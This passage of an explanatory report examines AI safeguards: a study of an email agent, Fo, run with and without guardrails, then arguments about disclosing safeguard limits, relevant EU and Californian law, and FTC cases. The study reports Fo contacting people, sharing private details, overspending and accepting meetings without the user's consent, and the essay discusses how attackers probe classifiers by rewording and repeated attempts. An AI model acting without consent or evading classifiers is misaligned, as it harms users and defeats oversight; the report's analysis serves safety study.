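The researchers ran Fo with and without its guardrails, the checks that can hold or change an action before it takes effect. The table shows how often something happened without the simulated user's agreement.

| What could go wrong | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
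|---|---|---|
| Fo contacts someone without permission | 6 of 70 runs | 3 of 69 |
| Fo gives private details to a third party | 5 of 31 | 3 of 32 |
| Fo spends more than the user approved | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Fo makes a false or unsourced claim | 2 of 21 | 0 of 20 |
| Fo follows a stranger's planted instructions | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Other mistakes, such as agreeing to a meeting | 4 of 36 | 4 of 36 |

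Overall, Fo avoided violations in 94% of runs with guardrails and 88% of runs without them. The difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to about 14 percentage points. When the researchers read the flagged cases themselves, they found five clear harms without guardrails and none with them.

The transcripts show why the protection had such a definite limit. With the guardrails on, Fo still decided to send much the same unwanted emails, but the guardrail stopped each one before it went out, and Fo then asked the user. Where no guardrail covered the situation, such as accepting a meeting in an email thread that the user had handed over, Fo committed the user as readily as it did with the guardrails off. The guardrails stopped particular actions but did not make Fo more cautious in general.

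A real user would see only the results. If Fo asked permission before sending several emails, the user might conclude that it always asks before committing them to something, and leave it to deal with a landlord. Fo might then agree, without asking, to an inspection on a day when the user was abroad. In Lee and See's terms, the user's trust would lack functional specificity, and each correct request for permission would have strengthened the user's false belief.

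The study can't show whether people think this way, because a language model played the user in every run. Its "trust rate" counts runs without a violation and does not measure anyone's trust. Wajo also has a commercial interest in a good result and had not yet checked how well its automated grader agreed with human raters. The headline score is therefore less persuasive than the admission about uncovered situations, which the company had little to gain from reporting.

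Some of the guardrails' errors would also be easy to overlook. In most of the messages that the privacy guardrail changed, it removed something the user had wanted to share, such as travel dates or a property's address. Unless Fo mentioned the change or the user reread the sent email, the user might not find out until the recipient asked for the missing information.

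## Reasons to keep limits secret and duties to state them

The main argument for keeping a safeguard's limits secret is that telling users about them also tells anyone who wants to get past the safeguard. For some safeguards, this is a good argument. Several laws still require companies to publish some information about their protections, but rarely require them to tell users what those protections miss.

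### The case for secrecy

If a company published a list of every kind of dangerous biology question its classifier misses, someone planning an attack would no longer have to look for a gap and risk a ban with each failed attempt. The list would be especially useful to unskilled people, who might otherwise give up. A user with an ordinary question about yeast would gain almost nothing from it.

Attackers also learn from each block they can see, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for hiding Fable 5's safeguard on AI development. A published boundary would shorten an attacker's search by showing where to start.

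If a company publishes too much about a safeguard against weapons, many people could die, whereas if it publishes too little, some people will lose a few hours to mistaken refusals or think the safeguard is better than it is. The company also can't take back what it publishes. When Anthropic replaced the passage about its hidden safeguard, other people's copies stayed online. A company that is unsure can withhold the information and publish it later.

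Governments make the same argument. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) describes an affidavit in which an FBI official argued that discussing the bureau's mobile phone trackers in court would reveal their limitations and help criminals develop countermeasures. The US tax authority keeps secret its formula for choosing which tax returns to audit and the scores the formula produces. The reasoning is that people who knew they were unlikely to be audited would cheat more.

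### Why a cipher can be public and a classifier may not be

Cryptographers have long taken the opposite view. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, holds that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a small piece of information that users can change, has to stay secret. Modern encryption follows this principle. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire points out that the widely used RSA method is entirely public and has withstood vigorous attacks, while each user's private key stays hidden.

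This works because guessing the key is hopeless. Many ciphers use a key of 128 binary digits, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all, and an attacker can't tell from a wrong guess how close it was. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it and keep the same cipher.

A classifier has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. It learns its boundary from examples, and even the developer doesn't know all the places where that boundary is wrong. Similar requests tend to get similar results, so an attacker can use the result of each attempt to help predict the next. Retraining the classifier is the closest thing to changing the key, but it takes more work and may leave many of the old errors in place.

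Repeated attempts are also more likely to get past a classifier than to break a good cipher. Suppose a classifier catches each harmful request with 99% probability, independently of the others. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the company bans the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a banned attacker may open another account, but the example suggests that limiting attempts can protect more than hiding the error rate.

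Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy will obtain their design, but they don't have to publish it. An AI developer can follow the principle by testing a safeguard against people who know exactly what it covers. If the safeguard fails the test, its protection depends on a secret that a leak or a patient attacker could reveal.

### Who gains more from disclosure

Computer security experts like to say that there is "no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships". Peter Swire, an American law professor and former White House privacy adviser, set out to reconcile the two. His 2004 model, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The names in this table are Swire's, and the examples are illustrations.

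| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **It helps attackers little** | Public domain: a street map that everyone already has | Open source: a cipher whose method experts can check for flaws |
| **It helps attackers a lot** | Military: the position of booby traps around a base | Information sharing: a warning about a software flaw that users can fix and hackers can exploit |

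Secrecy works best against a first attack. In his 2001 draft, Swire imagines a pit covered with leaves, which may catch one trespasser but not the next, who has heard about it. A hidden camera can stay useful for longer, because trespassers may never learn it is there. Secrecy loses value when attackers can easily try again and again, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they found. All three are common in attacks on mass-market software.

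A chatbot's visible refusal resembles Swire's pit, and an invisible intervention resembles his camera. Swire adds that defenders can keep moving the pits, so that old knowledge becomes useless. An AI company does something similar when it shifts a classifier's boundary. But *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, notes that Swire's model can't settle close cases because it ranks its factors only as high or low.

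Disclosing a safeguard's limits can help users more than attackers. Suppose an email assistant protects users by removing hidden instructions from messages but doesn't check attachments. Attackers can sign up for the assistant, send themselves test emails and share the results, so they would learn little from disclosure that they couldn't soon find out. Users are unlikely to run such tests, but if they know about the gap, they can open a stranger's invoice themselves instead of asking the assistant to summarise it. The assistant has many users, and the company can't warn only the honest ones. Swire expects disclosure to help defenders under these conditions. If the company could close the gap within a week, though, it might reasonably do so before announcing it.

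A classifier that blocks help with dangerous viruses protects other people from the user. Potential victims can't protect themselves by learning that it misses a particular kind of question, but the developer can fix the gap. Because the classifier runs on the company's servers, one repair protects everyone. This is close to Swire's military case, in which the defenders know who they are and have a chain of command that can improve the defence. Outside testers such as SecureBio can look for gaps under a confidentiality agreement, without the public learning the details.

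Secrecy would protect much less if the developer let anyone download the model and its classifier, because attackers could test both in private as often as they liked. The developer could also no longer repair every copy, so the people running those copies would need to know about the gaps to fix them.

### Whether people would exploit what they learned

Companies and governments often warn that people will "game the system" if they learn how it makes decisions. Cofone and Strandburg, both law professors, argue that this threat is often overstated. An algorithm usually relies on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know. People can game it only if a proxy is loosely related to what it stands in for, if they can change the proxy without too much expense or effort, and if they know enough about how the algorithm uses it.

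In one of their examples, an employer's algorithm favours tall applicants for a job stocking shelves. A short applicant who learns this can't make herself taller, but she can point out that short people reach the lower shelves more easily. In another, someone learns that paying debts on time improves a credit score and starts doing so to get a loan. This probably also makes her a safer borrower, so the lender loses nothing.

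The argument fits misuse classifiers less well. Cofone and Strandburg mainly discuss loans, jobs and parole, where much of the information comes from records that people can't easily alter. A chatbot's classifier works on text that the user wrote and can rewrite in seconds without changing what they intend to do with the answer. Wording is a loose proxy for intent and very easy to change, which makes gaming a realistic threat by Cofone and Strandburg's own conditions.

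Explaining a safeguard's limits is much less risky when the explanation goes to the person the safeguard protects. Someone who turns on a scam detector has no reason to fool it, although scammers do. Parental controls are a mixed case, because a parent may want to know their limits while the teenager they are meant to protect wants to get around them.

Even where gaming is possible, companies can usually disclose something safely. Credit bureaus reveal which factors affect a score without giving their exact weights, and Cofone and Strandburg think this often tells people too little to game the result. They also warn that decision-makers may exaggerate the threat of gaming to hide bias or poor design. An AI company whose classifier catches 60% of dangerous requests has more to hide than one whose classifier catches 99%, but both can cite gaming as their reason for publishing nothing. A company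 can also reduce gaming by building a classifier that is harder to fool, though this costs more than secrecy.

### Four levels of detail

Disclosure can be partial, but arguments about it often treat it as all or nothing. Byrden (2004) objected in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, a reply to Swire's article, that supporters of disclosure don't want to reveal everything. For an AI safeguard, it helps to separate four levels of disclosure, shown here with an invented email scam filter.

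| What the company states | Example | Value to a user | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories covered | The filter looks for fake invoices but not romance scams | High | Usually low, because a few tests would reveal it |
| Known gaps | It does not read attachments | High if the user can take a precaution | Depends on how specific the statement is |
| Measured error rates | It missed 12% of the fake invoices in a test | Moderate, and higher for an organisation choosing a filter | Low, because the rate doesn't show which ones get through |
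| Exact thresholds | It blocks any email that scores above 0.83 | Almost none | High, especially if the attacker can see the scores |

The categories matter most for calibrated trust. In the earlier calculation about unblocked answers, the user's large error came from a wrong belief about coverage, and a better detection rate barely changed the true risk. The exact threshold isn't in the formula and affects the user's risk only through the detection and false-alarm rates, which the company can publish directly.

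Known gaps are the hardest level of disclosure to judge. Users who know that a filter does not read attachments can be careful with them. But an exact description of the wording that gets past the filter would mostly help scammers, since few users would remember it when a suspicious email arrived. The company could still warn of the weakness in general terms, as OpenAI did when it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

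An error rate is useful only with a description of the test that produced it. A filter that misses 12% of ordinary scams may miss far more of those written to defeat it, and it can have a low average error rate yet catch almost nothing in one category. Ordinary users may need only a plain statement that the filter sometimes fails, but a bank choosing a filter for its customers needs the error rates.

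Developers already publish some of this information for safeguards against serious misuse, such as Anthropic's list of cybersecurity categories and SecureBio's refusal rates for Astra. Fear of attackers therefore can't justify complete silence, though it is still a good reason to withhold thresholds and detailed descriptions of failures. Stating the limits may not be enough, because in experiments on other tools, people often kept their false beliefs after being given explanations.

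### What EU and Californian law makes companies state

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services that carry or store what their users post. Article 14, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires these services to describe in their terms and conditions any restrictions on information that users provide. The description must be in clear language and cover the "policies, procedures, measures and tools" they use for moderation, including automated decisions. A social network therefore has to explain that software removes certain posts, but Article 14 doesn't expressly require it to list the harmful posts that the software misses.

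Article 15 comes closer, requiring services above a certain size to publish reports that include, in the wording Prighter gives, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Accuracy can be misleading, though. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts are illegal, software that removes nothing classifies 99% of the posts correctly and misses every illegal one. To know how much gets through, readers need the share of illegal posts that the software catches, which the phrase in Article 15 doesn't clearly require.

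Both articles also fit chatbots awkwardly because they concern information provided by users. That includes a post on a social network and arguably a prompt, but a chatbot's answer comes from the model. A company could plausibly argue that these rules don't cover a filter on its chatbot's answers.

The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 13* explains that these systems must come with clear and comprehensive instructions for use. According to INNOQ's *Article 13*, which presents the Act as it stood before the 2026 amendments, the instructions must cover the system's limitations, performance and residual risks. That could well include what a safeguard misses. The instructions go to the deployer, the organisation using the system. If a hiring tool filters CVs for hidden instructions, its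 supplier may have to tell the employer how the filter can fail, but Article 13 doesn't require anyone to tell the applicants.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU changed the timetable in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for many high-risk systems and 2028 for others. Most everyday uses of a general chatbot aren't high-risk in any case. According to the European Commission, Article 50 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. It doesn't require them to explain what the AI's safeguards cover.

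California's law on companion chatbots, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, deals more directly with a safeguard for users. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22602* (2026) bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025), operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites and warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. A parent who reads the warning learns of a general risk, but not which conversations the protocol might fail to catch.

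From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The Daily Journal notes that the law requires them to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods but gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. A count of referrals doesn't show how many users in crisis the system missed. An operator that reports 4,000 referrals may have missed 100 other users or 10,000. A higher count the following year could mean better detection, more users or more distress. To estimate the misses, the operator would have to check a sample of conversations in which the system made no referral.

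### Penalties for false claims about protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has no general rule requiring companies to list the limits of their safeguards. But it can act when a company deceives consumers, including by leaving out something important if the omission makes a claim misleading.

In 2020 the FTC accused the video-calling company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption since at least 2016 while keeping keys that could have let it access the content of meetings. A doctor who discussed a patient on Zoom might have believed nobody outside the call could listen, although Zoom had the means to. Zoom settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to set up a security programme and stop misrepresenting its protections.

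The 2024 case against NGL Labs is closer to AI safeguards. NGL ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers and claimed that its AI moderation filtered out cyberbullying and other harmful messages. The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that this claim was false. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. Parents who believed the claim would have had a false sense of security in the strict sense, caused by a false statement rather than an omission.

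Both companies had made specific claims that investigators could compare with the product. A company that advertises only "advanced safety features" gives them much less to check, so the threat of enforcement may encourage vague language as well as honesty. Vague advertising can still mislead. If an advertisement for a homework chatbot showed a young child using it alone, the FTC might argue that it implied more protection than the product gave, but that would be harder to prove than its case over NGL's claim about cyberbullying.

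The FTC is investigating the leading AI developers. The inquiry was reported at the end of September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not been public before (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). In October the agency demanded records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

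An inquiry isn't a finding that either company deceived anyone. But the FTC can demand unpublished test results and compare what a company told users with what it knew its safeguards missed. In some past advertising cases, the agency has also relied on surveys of what consumers thought an ad meant. A similar survey about chatbots would help show whether people believe the safeguards cover more than they do.
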